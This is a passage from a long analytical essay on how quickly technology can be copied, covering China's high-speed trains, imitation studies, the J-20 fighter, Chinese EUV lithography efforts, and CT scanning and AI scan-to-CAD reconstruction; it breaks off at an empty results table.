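According to Lin, Qin and Xie's *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (2016), under a typical contract the two sides adapted a foreign train to Chinese conditions together, and the maker supplied blueprints, manufacturing instructions and training for engineers. Kawasaki also set up an engineering company in Qingdao with its Chinese partner, Sifang (Kawasaki, *Joint Venture for Rolling Stock Engineering Company in China*, 2005).

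The makers did not explain their designs. Lin and colleagues write that Chinese engineers learned "the how but not the why" of building trains. Fu Zhihuan, the railway minister until 2003, writes in *Philosophical Reflection on Innovation and Development of China's High-speed Railway* (2021) that the factories received drawings, process documents, quality controls and test methods, which was everything they needed to make a train that passed inspection. The makers withheld their design calculations, research data, control software and reasons for choosing key values. For some time the Chinese could not adjust important settings on their own trains without foreign help.

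Fu also says that the makers refused to transfer the bogies, the onboard control network, the power converters and the air brakes. That seems too strong, because Alstom's contract covered seven key technologies, and its Chinese partners included one factory for bogies, another for converters and traction motors, and a third for train control. Lin and colleagues add that the ministry acquired motor and braking technology from other foreign suppliers. Most likely, Chinese factories learned to make or assemble much of this hardware but not to design it, and did not get the software that ran it.

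Chinese engineers later had to reverse engineer this missing knowledge. They were like someone who has the full drawings of the steel shaft but doesn't know which features matter. Government policy, under the slogan "introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate," was to buy foreign technology, work out how it functions, make it at home, and then change it enough to have a Chinese product. Cheung and colleagues note that the national science plan for 2006–2020 likewise counts absorbing and upgrading imports as a form of indigenous innovation.

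### From the CRH2 to the CR450

| Date | Event | Time since the 2004 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | First Chinese-built CRH2 leaves the factory | 21 months |
| January 2007 | CRH2 trains begin carrying passengers | 27 months |
| December 2007 | Sifang starts building a faster version | 38 months |
| August 2008 | Beijing–Tianjin line opens with trains running at up to 350 km/h | 46 months |
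| Autumn 2010 | CRH380A enters service | 6 years |
| June 2017 | Fuxing trains enter service | Nearly 13 years |
| December 2024 | CR450 prototypes appear | 20 years |
| December 2026 | CR450 design finalised | 22 years |

Measured by the milestones used for weapons, the CRH2 took 21 months from the contract to a first working example and 27 months to acceptance. Volume production is harder to date, but Sifang probably reached it about two and a half years after the contract, since a national timetable change in April 2007 relied on dozens of the new trains.

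These delays are about as short as they could have been. Alstom signed its contract on 10 October 2004 and shipped its first complete train from its Italian factory in December 2006, according to *From Savigliano to Changchun* (2006). The original maker therefore took 26 months, five more than Sifang needed to finish its first CRH2. Sifang had the advantage of building an existing Japanese model with many Japanese parts, but the comparison still suggests that learning to build the train added little to the time any customer waits for a new one.

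The Soviet copy of the B-29 first flew nearly as quickly, after 23 months, but the air force did not accept one for another ten months. The first Chinese-built CRH2s entered passenger service about six months after leaving the factory.

Changing the design took longer. Even the CRH380 series, meant for speeds of up to 380 km/h, was not wholly Chinese. It included trains developed from the Kawasaki and Siemens models. It also included a Bombardier model engineered partly in Europe, as Bombardier said when it won the order for 80 of them.

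The Fuxing was a new design built to a single Chinese standard. According to Fu, the railways wanted a common standard because the four imported families had different couplers, control systems, wheel sizes and seating plans, so a train of one type could not tow or replace another, and depots had to stock spares for all of them. The Fuxing arrived almost 13 years after the first contracts, slightly longer than Shenyang took to get from the Su-27 licence to the J-11B. By then the roles had partly reversed, with Bombardier's half-owned Chinese venture building 120 Fuxing cars to the Chinese standard.

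On 23 July 2011, partway through the 13 years, a high-speed train ran into a stationary one near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. *Conceiving Chinese Speed* (Xiao, 2024) reports that state investigators blamed defective signal design, careless safety checks and poor handling of a lightning fault. The trains themselves were not the cause, but the railways cut speeds and slowed construction, and Fu says they stopped rushing to finish lines. The accident is a reason to doubt that the whole system could safely have sustained its 2004–2011 pace.

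The newest train, the CR450, should carry passengers at 400 km/h. The state railway completed its design approval on 5 December 2026, after 70 type tests and 600,000 kilometres of trial running, according to Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026). The train still needs a type certificate and a manufacturing licence before mass production, People's Daily (2026) reports. A single train running non-stop at 400 km/h could cover 600,000 kilometres in about 62 days, but testing the two prototypes took most of two years. One reason is that the railway wanted results from all four seasons, including snow in January, and adding engineers would not have shortened that wait.

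China had 50,400 kilometres of high-speed line at the end of 2025, about 70 per cent of the world's total and a third more than in 2020. It also had 3,149 standard eight-car units built for 300 to 350 km/h. The network's growth now depends on money, land and construction crews, and hardly at all on how long Sifang took to learn to build a Japanese train.

### The parts that stayed foreign

Chinese factories built complete trains years before they made all the parts. Siemens' *Velaro CN high-speed trains for China Railway (CR)* describes a 16-car train, developed with Chinese partners from the CRH3, for which Siemens still supplied traction equipment, bogies and train controls. In 2021 Fu wrote that China still imported a few key products and bought much of its design software abroad.

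He doesn't name the products, but bearings were probably among them. Fuxing trains entered service with axle bearings from European and Japanese makers. These bearings have a simple shape, but they must be made to very fine tolerances from very clean steel and run for years without cracking. As with turbine blades, a copier can measure one easily and still be unable to make it well. The buyer also had little reason to risk using a copy, since a failed bearing can derail a train and imported ones were available.

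Power electronics technology came instead through an acquisition. In 2008 a subsidiary of CSR, Sifang's parent company, bought control of Dynex, a British maker of high-power semiconductors, gaining its engineers and processes as well as its products. Brakes also seem to be Chinese now, at least on the newest trains. The engineer who told People's Daily that the CR450 had met its braking target, a full stop from 400 km/h within 6,500 metres, works for a company owned by the Chinese railway research academy.

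If the copying delay were measured until every part was made in China, it would be well over a decade, closer to the Spey jet engine's than to 21 months. The railways did not have to wait that long, because foreign suppliers kept delivering the parts that Chinese factories could not yet make.

### Why it went so fast

Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, had advised the Chinese not to hurry. Japan had taken 30 years to raise its trains' speed to 300 km/h, Caixin reports. Zhang Shuguang, a ministry official, thought China might need more than a decade to catch up alone. He was defending the decision to import, so he had a reason to overstate how long catching up alone would take.

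Fu had the opposite bias, because he had backed Chinese-designed trains as minister. He argues that the factories learned quickly because they already knew a great deal, and the record mostly supports him. They had developed more than 20 types of locomotive and built thousands of them. China had a test track dating from 1958 and a roller rig for high-speed vehicles dating from 1992. In 1999 it began building a 405-kilometre line, partly to try out higher speeds, and a Chinese train called the China Star reached 321.5 km/h there in tests.

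But the China Star's axles overheated in trial service, Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports, and the railways restricted its speed and later retired it. Before they had any foreign drawings, Chinese engineers could build a very fast train but had not yet built one that ran reliably every day. The transfer probably saved the most time in making trains reliable.

The magazine still gives the train some credit for helping the ministry bargain, since the ministry could say that it had an alternative. But the magazine attributes the speed mainly to the state's control of the whole network. A carmaker could sell to millions of Chinese drivers, but a train maker had only one possible customer and would be shut out of China if it lost the tender. Siemens's return in 2005 on worse terms is good evidence that this leverage worked. Bargaining power explains why the makers agreed to teach, but the factories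 also needed the absorptive capacity that Fu describes in order to learn.

Demand was assured as well. An order for 60 trains justified new tooling and gave workers dozens of chances to repeat the same job. In 2009 the ministry ordered 140 more from Sifang for 45 billion yuan. Under a February 2008 agreement between the two ministries, the science ministry also put nearly 10 billion yuan into a research programme involving 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 laboratories and engineering centres.

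Lin and colleagues used patents to try to measure the effect of the transfer itself. The train makers had 33 affiliated firms in 25 cities. The researchers compared patenting before and after 2004, in those cities and elsewhere, and in the technologies that China imported and those it did not. Combining these comparisons should remove growth that affected every city or every technology. In the train-making cities, patenting in the imported technologies rose 42 per cent more than it otherwise would have. When they excluded the train makers and their registered suppliers, the additional rise was still 20 per cent.

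The benefits went mainly to technologies similar to the imported ones, and cities with strong university research in related fields gained more. In the 2016 version of the study, being near a train-making city brought no advantage. The published version, *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?* (2021), finds that firms close to the receiving factories gained in patents, productivity and revenue. The two findings are compatible if the knowledge seldom spread beyond the city.

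This is fairly good evidence that the transfer spread skills beyond the firms that paid for it, but weaker evidence about why China got high-speed trains so quickly. The industry had research money and a building boom in the same years, and the study can't fully separate their effects from those of the foreign blueprints. Much of the increase was also in utility models, which are Chinese patents for modest changes to a product's shape or structure.

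### Copying or re-innovation

Kawasaki came to regret the deal. *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (Fitzpatrick 2013) quotes a company representative, Harada Takuma, as saying that the licence allowed China to use the blueprints and know-how only at home. But by 2010 Sifang's parent company was offering trains for export. In summer 2011 Ohashi threatened legal action if Chinese patent applications abroad broke the contracts. In 2010 an Alstom executive had claimed more broadly that around 90 per cent of the technology in use came from foreign partners or equipment.

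The ministry replied that the CRH380A was a different train from the CRH2. Xinhua's *China's high-speed rail better than Shinkansen* (2011) gives the CRH380A 9,600 kilowatts of power against the CRH2's 4,800, a top speed of 380 km/h against 200 to 250, and a derailment coefficient of 0.13 against 0.73. That coefficient, the ratio of a wheel's sideways force on the rail to its downward force, depends on the track as well as the train, so it is weak evidence of who designed the bogie. The power and speed figures suggest substantial new engineering, but a much-improved train can still be based on licensed technology.

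The ministry's earlier statements also weaken its claim to independence. In November 2010 it said that Chinese industry had produced the new trains by learning from, compiling and "re-innovating" foreign technology, according to Planetizen's *Chinese HSR Producers Accused of Copying Technology* (2010). A year earlier, people familiar with the 140-train order had described its 350 km/h trains as using Kawasaki's technology under licence, as George Gao reported in *China to buy bullet trains made with Kawasaki tech*. That order almost certainly produced the CRH380A.

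Kawasaki's case also had a weakness. China had filed 21 international patent applications, but according to China Daily's *Safeguarding train technologies* (2011), they came mainly from the railway research academy and CNR, which had worked with Alstom and Siemens. CNR's rival CSR, whose factory had learned from Kawasaki, was still only considering a US application. Patent law also allows a licensee to patent its own improvements, though not the technology it received.

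*Heading Off Track* (2021), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, later widened the complaint, accusing Chinese rail firms of benefiting from stolen intellectual property and huge subsidies and urging other countries to exclude them from contracts. "Stolen" is a poor description of drawings that the makers sold, but it could fairly apply to exports if the licence forbade them. Neither side has published the licence, and no court ruled on the question because Kawasaki had dropped its plan to sue by April 2013.

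## Whether copying slows as products grow more complex

A B-29 took much longer to copy than a flying bomb, but it had also taken longer to develop. If copying always takes the same share of the original development time, a finished example saves the same proportion of that time for a stealth fighter as for a fuel can. If that share rises with complexity, examples become less useful as technology advances, and copiers have to rely more on their own engineers and factories.

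### Imitation in ordinary industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, collected data from firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield (1984) reports in *R&D and Innovation* that rivals needed, on average, about 70 per cent of the innovator's time and 65 per cent of the innovator's cost to bring out an imitation.

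Mansfield measured the time from when the imitator began research on its version until that version went on sale. This includes building a prototype or pilot plant, equipping a factory and starting production. It leaves out the time a rival spent noticing the product and deciding to imitate it, which probably accounted for most of the delay in copying the jerrycan.

The imitators in Mansfield's study had more to work from than the finished product. They were legal competitors, often in the same trade, who could read patents and journals, buy from the same suppliers and hire people who knew the field. They also did not have to match the original part for part. Some had to avoid doing so, and Mansfield included the cost of inventing around a patent in the cost of imitation. A copier with only the finished product would probably have needed more than 70 per cent of the time the original took.

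About 60 per cent of the patented products had imitators within four years. That period begins when the original goes on sale, so it includes the time rivals spent deciding whether to copy it. Patents were a weak barrier for most products. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. One cause was the share of the innovator's spending that went to research, presumably because an imitator can skip much of the research but still has to build the factory. Another was whether the product was a drug that needed government approval.

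Richard Levin and three colleagues got broadly similar answers from a survey of about 650 research managers, published in 1987. In most industries, the managers thought duplicating a rival's major new product would cost more than half what the rival had spent on research and development, and that a patent would raise the cost further. They also thought reverse engineering was more useful for learning about a rival's products than about its manufacturing processes. These were opinions about typical cases, so they are weaker evidence than Mansfield's data on particular products.

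Neither study measured complexity, and both are about 40 years old. They show that imitation usually saved some time and money in ordinary industries, but not whether it saves less as products become more complex.

### The argument that imitation has become harder

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that copying slows as products grow more complex. Their 2018 paper, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, challenges the belief that rising powers can catch up cheaply by using the leading power's research. Their argument has four steps.

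1. Military technology has become far more complex since the late nineteenth century. A modern weapon can have hundreds of thousands of components, must work in extreme conditions and has to survive an enemy's attempts to defeat it.
2. A copier therefore needs a much more advanced industrial and scientific base than copiers once did.
3. Much of the knowledge needed to make such weapons is tacit and divided among a great many people. Stealing the blueprints or hiring one key engineer is no longer enough.
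4. Imitation therefore saves much less time and money than it used to, and globalisation, civilian components and better communications have not made up the difference.

In an interview with Franz-Stefan Gady for The Diplomat, the Gillis gave examples of the small mistakes they have in mind. Impurities can ruin a cast turbine blade, as can slight variations in the diameter of its cooling holes. Rinsing a new weld in water with too much chloroform can also cause a failure. Even a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it, so a copier who can make every part can still fail when assembling them.

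The first three steps are plausible, and the copied jet engines support them. The fourth does not follow automatically, because complexity makes the original harder to develop too. Suppose the original maker spends a time D on research and design and a time P on learning to produce and test the product. If a finished example saves the copier a share s of the design time, and the copier is otherwise as capable as the maker, the copier's time as a fraction of the maker's is

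1 − s × D/(D + P).

If design takes 40 per cent of the maker's time and having the product to study saves the copier three-quarters of that, the copier needs 70 per cent of the maker's time, the same as Mansfield's average. If design takes only 20 per cent, the copier needs 85 per cent. So copying saves a smaller share of the time if complexity adds more to production and testing than to design. That may well have happened with jet engines, but it need not happen with every complex product.

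Even if copying saves a smaller share of development time as products grow more complex, it may save more years. Cutting 30 per cent from a five-year project saves a year and a half, while cutting 15 per cent from a twenty-year project saves three years.

The formula also assumes that the copier is as good at production as the original maker. Three of the earlier copies suggest how much this assumption matters.

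| Copy | Milestone | Copier's time | Original maker's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JB-2 flying bomb | First powered flight | 3 months | 6 months | 50% |
| Tu-4 bomber | First flight | 23 months | 25 months | 92% |
| RD-500 jet engine | First run | 10½ months | Under 6 months, for the similar Nene | Over 175% |

The engine had far fewer parts than the bomber but has the worst ratio, because the Soviet engineers lacked Rolls-Royce's alloy and experience. Complexity seems to slow a copier mainly by increasing the number of things the copier can't yet make. A simple product can also be slow to copy if it needs one unfamiliar material.

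### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. Before the First World War, Germany set out to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship whose uniform battery of big guns made older battleships obsolete. Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, and the first German ship of the same kind, Nassau, followed less than three years later, in October 1909. China has tried to match American stealth fighters, and its J-20 entered service about 11 years after the F-22.

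Andrea Gilli told Gady that if imitation were simple, China should have found it easy, because it had foreign investment, an enormous volume of trade and a large espionage programme. If China still struggled, those advantages must matter less than people assume.

This is reasonable as far as espionage is concerned, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, Germany was already one of the world's leading makers of steel, guns and machinery in 1906, while China's aircraft industry was well behind the West when it began work on the J-20. The longer delay could therefore reflect a weaker copier as well as a harder product. Second, neither country was copying from an example, since Germany had no Dreadnought to take apart and China had no F-22. Gilli and Gilli are mainly concerned with matching the performance of the best weapons, which an independent designer can also do.

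Serbia shot down an F-117, an American stealth aircraft, in 1999, and Russian and Chinese specialists examined the wreckage extensively, according to *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019). The wreckage clearly did not give China a quick way to build a stealth fighter, since its J-20 first appeared about 11 years after the shootdown. That gap does not measure how long copying took, because the J-20 is a very different aircraft from the F-117.

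Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh objected to the article in a letter to the same journal, which printed it with the authors' reply as *Correspondence* (2019). Mauro Gilli told Gady that political scientists most often objected that a country could copy a weapon if it had the political will. He answered that some skills take years of practice however much a government wants them. China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet he said its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

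Another objection was that a country may not need to copy the leading power's weapons, because a missile costing about a million dollars can threaten a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but noted that China was also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so its leaders evidently did not think missiles were enough.

The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China was behind only the United States in stealth technology. The Gillis replied that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, since a couple of badly tightened fasteners can make a stealth fighter visible to radar. They also found it remarkable that stealth had spread so slowly. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, yet no other country had matched the American F-22.

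### The J-20 since 2018

The Gillis did not expect American superiority to end quickly. They named weaknesses in the J-20, including underpowered engines and flaws in its flight-control software and stealth design. Eight years after their article, the evidence on these weaknesses is mixed.

China has learned to build the J-20 fighter in quantity. The aircraft entered service about six years after it appeared in late 2010, when some Western observers thought it was at best a technology demonstrator. The estimates below come from *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026).

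| Date | Estimated J-20s | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | About 50 | Built, probably including pre-production aircraft |
| Late 2022 | At least 200 | Received, judging by construction numbers |
| Mid-2024 | About 195 | Inducted into service |
| Autumn 2025 | 300 | Built, judging by a serial number |
| Mid-2026 | About 500 | Delivered |

The last two figures are hard to reconcile. In a 2026 report, the British think tank RUSI estimated that production had reached around 120 J-20s a year by late 2025. At that rate, the total would have been about 400 by mid-2026. Reaching 500 would have required roughly twice that rate, unless the aircraft with the 300th serial number was built well before anyone photographed it. Even 400 would be more than twice the 185 F-22s in the US Air Force.

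The prediction about engines has proved more accurate. Early J-20s used Russian engines, and China later switched to its own WS-10. The more powerful WS-15 is supposed to let the J-20 fly faster than sound without burning extra fuel in an afterburner. A prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023. But Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that when the upgraded J-20A rehearsed for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026, the aircraft observers could identify still had WS-10s. The WS-15 may still have problems, or the air force may have decided that the latest WS-10 is good enough.

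Outsiders can't tell whether the J-20 matches the F-22 in stealth, because both governments keep the measurements secret. The head of the US Air Force in the Pacific said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over". Early in 2025 another American general, who was more worried about numbers, predicted that by 2027 China would have five fighters of the J-20's generation for every three the United States kept in the western Pacific.

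Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that engines would remain difficult to copy, and may be right about stealth. Their argument was less useful for predicting the military balance, because somewhat inferior fighters can still erode an opponent's superiority if there are enough of them. They also judged the J-20 only about two years after it entered service, when China had built very few.

### Machines for printing chips

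The extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is probably the hardest product that anyone is now known to be copying. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and EUV machines print the finest ones. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at about $250 million each. The machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000 °C plasma that gives off the light. The mirrors that focus the light take months to make.

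In December 2025, Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed to produce the first chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The project's team may never have had a complete EUV machine to take apart, since ASML says it has never sold one to a customer in China. But the team included former ASML engineers, some of them recently retired, who worked under false names. The people who described the project to Reuters said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting chip specialists abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan. ASML's former head of light-source technology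 now leads a Chinese research team in the same field.

The team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras recorded each desk, and those who succeeded received bonuses. The recordings would show the order of disassembly, but not how the supplier polished a mirror.

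Optics have been the main obstacle, because the team could not get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The engineers also tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. They made theirs many times larger to get more power, so the prototype is not a close copy.

ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and says commercial chips followed in 2019, 18 years later. If the Chinese prototype makes working chips in 2028 or 2030, that step will have taken three to five years. The difference is not a fair measure of the time saved by copying, because making a working chip on a prototype is much easier than producing chips for sale, and the Chinese team began with a technology that ASML had already shown to work.

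News since then suggests slow progress. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). At the end of September, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, said that China was still developing EUV machines and relied on the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) kind (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026).

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. It produced 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), whereas chip factories have needed around 250 watts or more. The company hopes to sell it in three to five years. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable machine within ten years.

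Expert forecasts have been too cautious about China's DUV machines, at least about when the first would appear. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make the most advanced type at commercial scale around the mid-2030s. A month later, news broke that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production, with the first machines due at three Chinese chipmakers that year, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. But James puts Chinese output at only five machines a year, against ASML's 130. If output doubled every year from 2026, it would not reach ASML's present level until about 2031, so the forecast about commercial scale could still be roughly right.

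The Chinese machines may also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the most advanced one, which Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC are testing, has Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells such optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China got its machine into factories before it could make the hardest component, as it did with the J-11B fighter. Output could then depend on how many lenses it can obtain.

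Lithography supports the Gillis' claim that people matter more than documents, but a government can recruit some of those people. China seems to have found it easier to hire ASML's engineers than to reproduce Zeiss's workshops.

### The copies missing from the record

All these comparisons depend on which copies people attempted and which left a record. A failed copy may leave only a few test reports, as the T24 machine gun did, or only an announcement. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist in EUV technology, told Jo that China had drawn attention a few years earlier by announcing a less advanced lithography machine, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

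Announcements also tend to come early. State-funded teams need to show results, and Ahn suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Measuring the delay only up to the announcement therefore makes copying look faster than it is.

Leaving out unfinished projects causes a similar error. Suppose ten copying projects begin in the same year. Four succeed after three years, three succeed after six, and three are still unfinished after twelve. The seven successful projects took 4.3 years on average, but the average for all ten must be at least 6.6 years. The three unfinished projects probably involve the hardest products, so leaving them out also hides much of the effect of complexity on copying time.

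A firm or ministry also usually chooses to copy products it thinks its factories can make, and it avoids the hardest parts if it can. Tupolev did not have to copy the B-29's engine, and Shenzhen's phone makers never copied a chip. The recorded times therefore underestimate how long it would take to copy products that nobody would have chosen. Sanctions can counter this selection by forcing a country to attempt something it would much rather have bought.

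A list of copying delays can understate how much complexity slows copying, because copiers tend to take on harder products as their skills improve. Shenyang's J-7 took six to eight years to reach limited production in the 1960s. The J-11B, a far more complicated fighter, took five or six years to enter service in the 2000s, but by then the factory had decades more experience and had already built Su-27s with Russian help.

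Mansfield's four-year figure avoids part of this problem because he started with a list of original products and counted those nobody had imitated. About 40 per cent of the patented products had no imitation after four years, but the figure does not show whether rivals had tried and failed or had never tried. A similar count for weapons would have to start with every major design of a given period, including those no other country tried to copy.

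## Recovering designs automatically from scans and machine code

The Soviet Union needed a thousand draughtsmen to turn a dismantled B-29 into drawings. Software can now do much of that work. A scanner can record the shape of a small part in about an hour, and since 2025 AI has become good at turning the shape of a single part into an editable design. Recovering the design of a whole machine that nobody has taken apart is still much harder. Language models can also turn the machine code inside a product back into code a programmer can read, though not always accurately.

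### From X-rays to a surface

Industrial computed tomography (CT) works much like a hospital scan, except that the part usually rotates while the X-ray source stays still. At each angle, a detector records how much radiation gets through the part. A computer uses these images to calculate how strongly the material absorbs X-rays in each voxel, a tiny block in a three-dimensional grid. Software then finds where metal meets air and covers that boundary with a mesh of polygons, usually triangles. According to Machine Design's *Computed Tomography (CT) For 3D Scans Of Industrial Parts*, a model can have from thousands of polygons to 50 million.

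A mesh is good enough for 3D printing, but an engineer who wants to widen a hole has to move triangles, because the mesh doesn't store the hole's diameter. The last step is therefore to rebuild the shape as a computer-aided design (CAD) model, which consists of features such as holes and cylinders with editable sizes.

One X-ray computed tomography (CT) scan captures both the inside and outside of a part, and a complicated part takes little longer than a simple one, as Dewulf, Bosse and colleagues explain in *Advances in the metrological traceability and performance of X-ray computed tomography*. Resolution depends largely on the part's size, because the image of the whole part normally has to fit on a detector 1,000 to 4,000 pixels wide. With a 2,000-pixel detector, a scan of an 18-centimetre steel shaft has voxels about 0.09 millimetres across, while the tolerance on the shaft's bearing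 seat might be only 0.02 millimetres. Software can locate a surface more finely than one voxel, and Quality Magazine reports measuring uncertainties as low as 0.01 millimetres for some components. That is still half the tolerance, so a micrometer is better for measuring the bearing seat. CT is more useful for cooling passages and other places a micrometer can't reach.

In theory, a sharp reconstruction needs at least π/2 projections for every pixel across the detector, or about 3,100 for a detector 2,000 pixels wide. At one second each, they would take about 52 minutes. Operators often use fewer projections to save time.

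Dense metal is a harder limit. Dewulf and colleagues give these approximate maximum thicknesses for X-ray tubes of different voltages:

| Tube voltage | Steel | Aluminium | Plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 kV | 5 mm | 30 mm | 90 mm |
| 225 kV | 40 mm | 150 mm | 250 mm |
| 450 kV | 70 mm | 250 mm | 450 mm |

If too little radiation gets through the object, the reconstruction fills with noise and false shapes. Metal also absorbs the weaker X-rays first, which distorts the image because the usual calculation assumes it absorbs all of them equally. An ordinary industrial scanner can handle a turbine blade but not an assembled jet engine, which is too thick.

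### Separating the parts of a machine

Gruber, Reims and colleagues (2022), in *An annotated instance segmentation XXL-CT data-set from a historic airplane*, describe a scan of an entire aircraft, the Me 163, a small German rocket fighter from the Second World War. They used a particle accelerator to produce X-rays with up to 20 times the energy of those from a 450 kV tube. They removed the wings and made four scans, which took about 17 days in total. The voxels measured 0.33 by 0.33 by 0.6 millimetres, small enough to show individual rivets but far too large to show how tightly the rivets fitted.

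The scan recorded where there was metal but not where one part ended and the next began. Much of the aircraft consists of thin sheets pressed against each other with barely visible edges, so people had to draw the boundaries using their knowledge of how aircraft are built. They worked on blocks of about 17 by 17 by 31 centimetres, the fullest of which contained well over a hundred parts. The first two blocks took about 350 working hours each, partly because the annotator was still learning. Later blocks took 10 to 50 per cent of that time, and a second person then spent up to 120 hours correcting each one. The fuselage scans would fill about 4,600 such blocks, though many contain little but air.

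In 2023 the same institute held a contest to automate this work. *Instance Segmentation XXL-CT Challenge of a Historic Airplane* (Gruber, Engster and colleagues, 2024) reports that eleven teams or individuals registered, but only one submitted a result on time. Another finished eight weeks late. One entrant who dropped out admitted underestimating the problem. The method submitted on time looked promising for larger components such as plates and valves. Image-recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the contest is weak evidence of what is possible now.

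A copier can avoid the problem by taking the machine apart. NASA did this with the F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, to find out whether an updated version could power its next large rocket. NASA still had drawings and data packages for the engine, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), but 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* calls the blueprints incomplete. A NASA fact sheet gives the F-1 as an example of old hardware with no drawings or three-dimensional models, which probably means it had no computer models. NASA engineers said at the time that the original builders had adjusted each engine by hand and that the drawings left out many of these changes.

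The engineers used structured light instead of X-rays. A projector casts a striped pattern onto the part, and two cameras record how the surface distorts the stripes. Each view captures millions of points, but only on surfaces the cameras can see. As Ivester describes in *Structured Light Scanning and Capabilities*, the team scanned the outside of the complete engine, took it apart, scanned the components and assembled the scans on a computer, so they could measure the inside of the assembled engine. According to 3D Systems, which sold the software, the job covered more than 400 major parts and took four months. The company doesn't say how many people worked on the job.

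*Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012) presented the scanning work in August 2012. In January 2013, NASA test-fired the engine's gas generator, which drives the fuel and oxygen pumps, and it produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust. The engineers had cleaned and scanned two old generators and 3D-printed some new metal parts for the test. Because most of the hardware was original, the firing showed that a 1960s generator still worked, but it did not show that the scans were enough to build one. Airport Technology reports that NASA later tested a 3D-printed generator and compared it with the old one. That test is better evidence, but NASA also had the drawings and the original hardware, and it never put a new F-1 into production.

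### Turning a mesh into a design

A CAD program can store the steel shaft as a series of commands, such as drawing a circle, stretching it into a cylinder, and cutting a groove. Scan-to-CAD software tries to recover such a series from the finished shape. DeepCAD, released in 2021, supplied a large collection of designs stored as commands, which researchers still use for training and testing. Point2CAD (2024) took a more geometrical approach, dividing a cloud of measured points into groups, fitting a surface to each, and finding the edges where the surfaces met. CAD-Recode (2025) used a language model to turn the points directly into a short Python program that builds the part.

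CAD-Recode writes its whole program without seeing what it builds, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The system in *CADENA* (Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues, 2026) adds one command at a time. It overlays a picture of the target in green and its own unfinished model in red, so green areas show missing material and red areas show excess. It then writes another command, carries it out and compares the two again. Its main training stage used 18 million examples from computer-generated programs, so every shape came with the correct next command.

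Language models are better at choosing the right kind of feature than at getting its dimensions exactly right. *CADFather* (Savrasov, Elistratov et al., 2026) therefore combines CADENA with geometric fitting and a tool that fine-tunes the numbers, and a second AI model decides which to use at each step. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov et al., 2026) divides the work more strictly. Its software measures the mesh and labels every line, arc and hole it finds. A general-purpose AI model then chooses which ones to use and how to combine them, and the software fills in nearly all the measured values. This system did best, although nobody had trained its AI model specifically for reconstruction.

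Researchers judge these systems by several measures. Surface distance is the typical gap between points on the original and points on the reconstruction. Volume overlap is the volume the two shapes share, divided by the total volume they cover together. The invalid share is the proportion of attempts that fail to produce a usable shape.

Overlap can make a poor copy look good. A 32-sided prism fitted inside a cylinder overlaps it by 99.4 per cent but would be useless as a bearing seat. A 20-millimetre shaft that is 0.02 millimetres too thick scores 99.8 per cent, even though the error uses up the whole tolerance. Kabisov and colleagues therefore added a surface match score, which also checks that surfaces face the same way. They also found that scores depend heavily on which failures researchers leave out of the average. One older system's overlap on mechanical parts rose from 47.6 to 67.0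 per cent when they changed only the rule for which parts to include.

The table compares results on DeepCAD's mostly simple shapes with results on MCB, a collection of mechanical components. Kabisov and colleagues tested the full sets, and Pavlov and colleagues tested a sample of 300 parts from each.

| System | Parts tested | DeepCAD overlap | MCB overlap | MCB surface match | MCB invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
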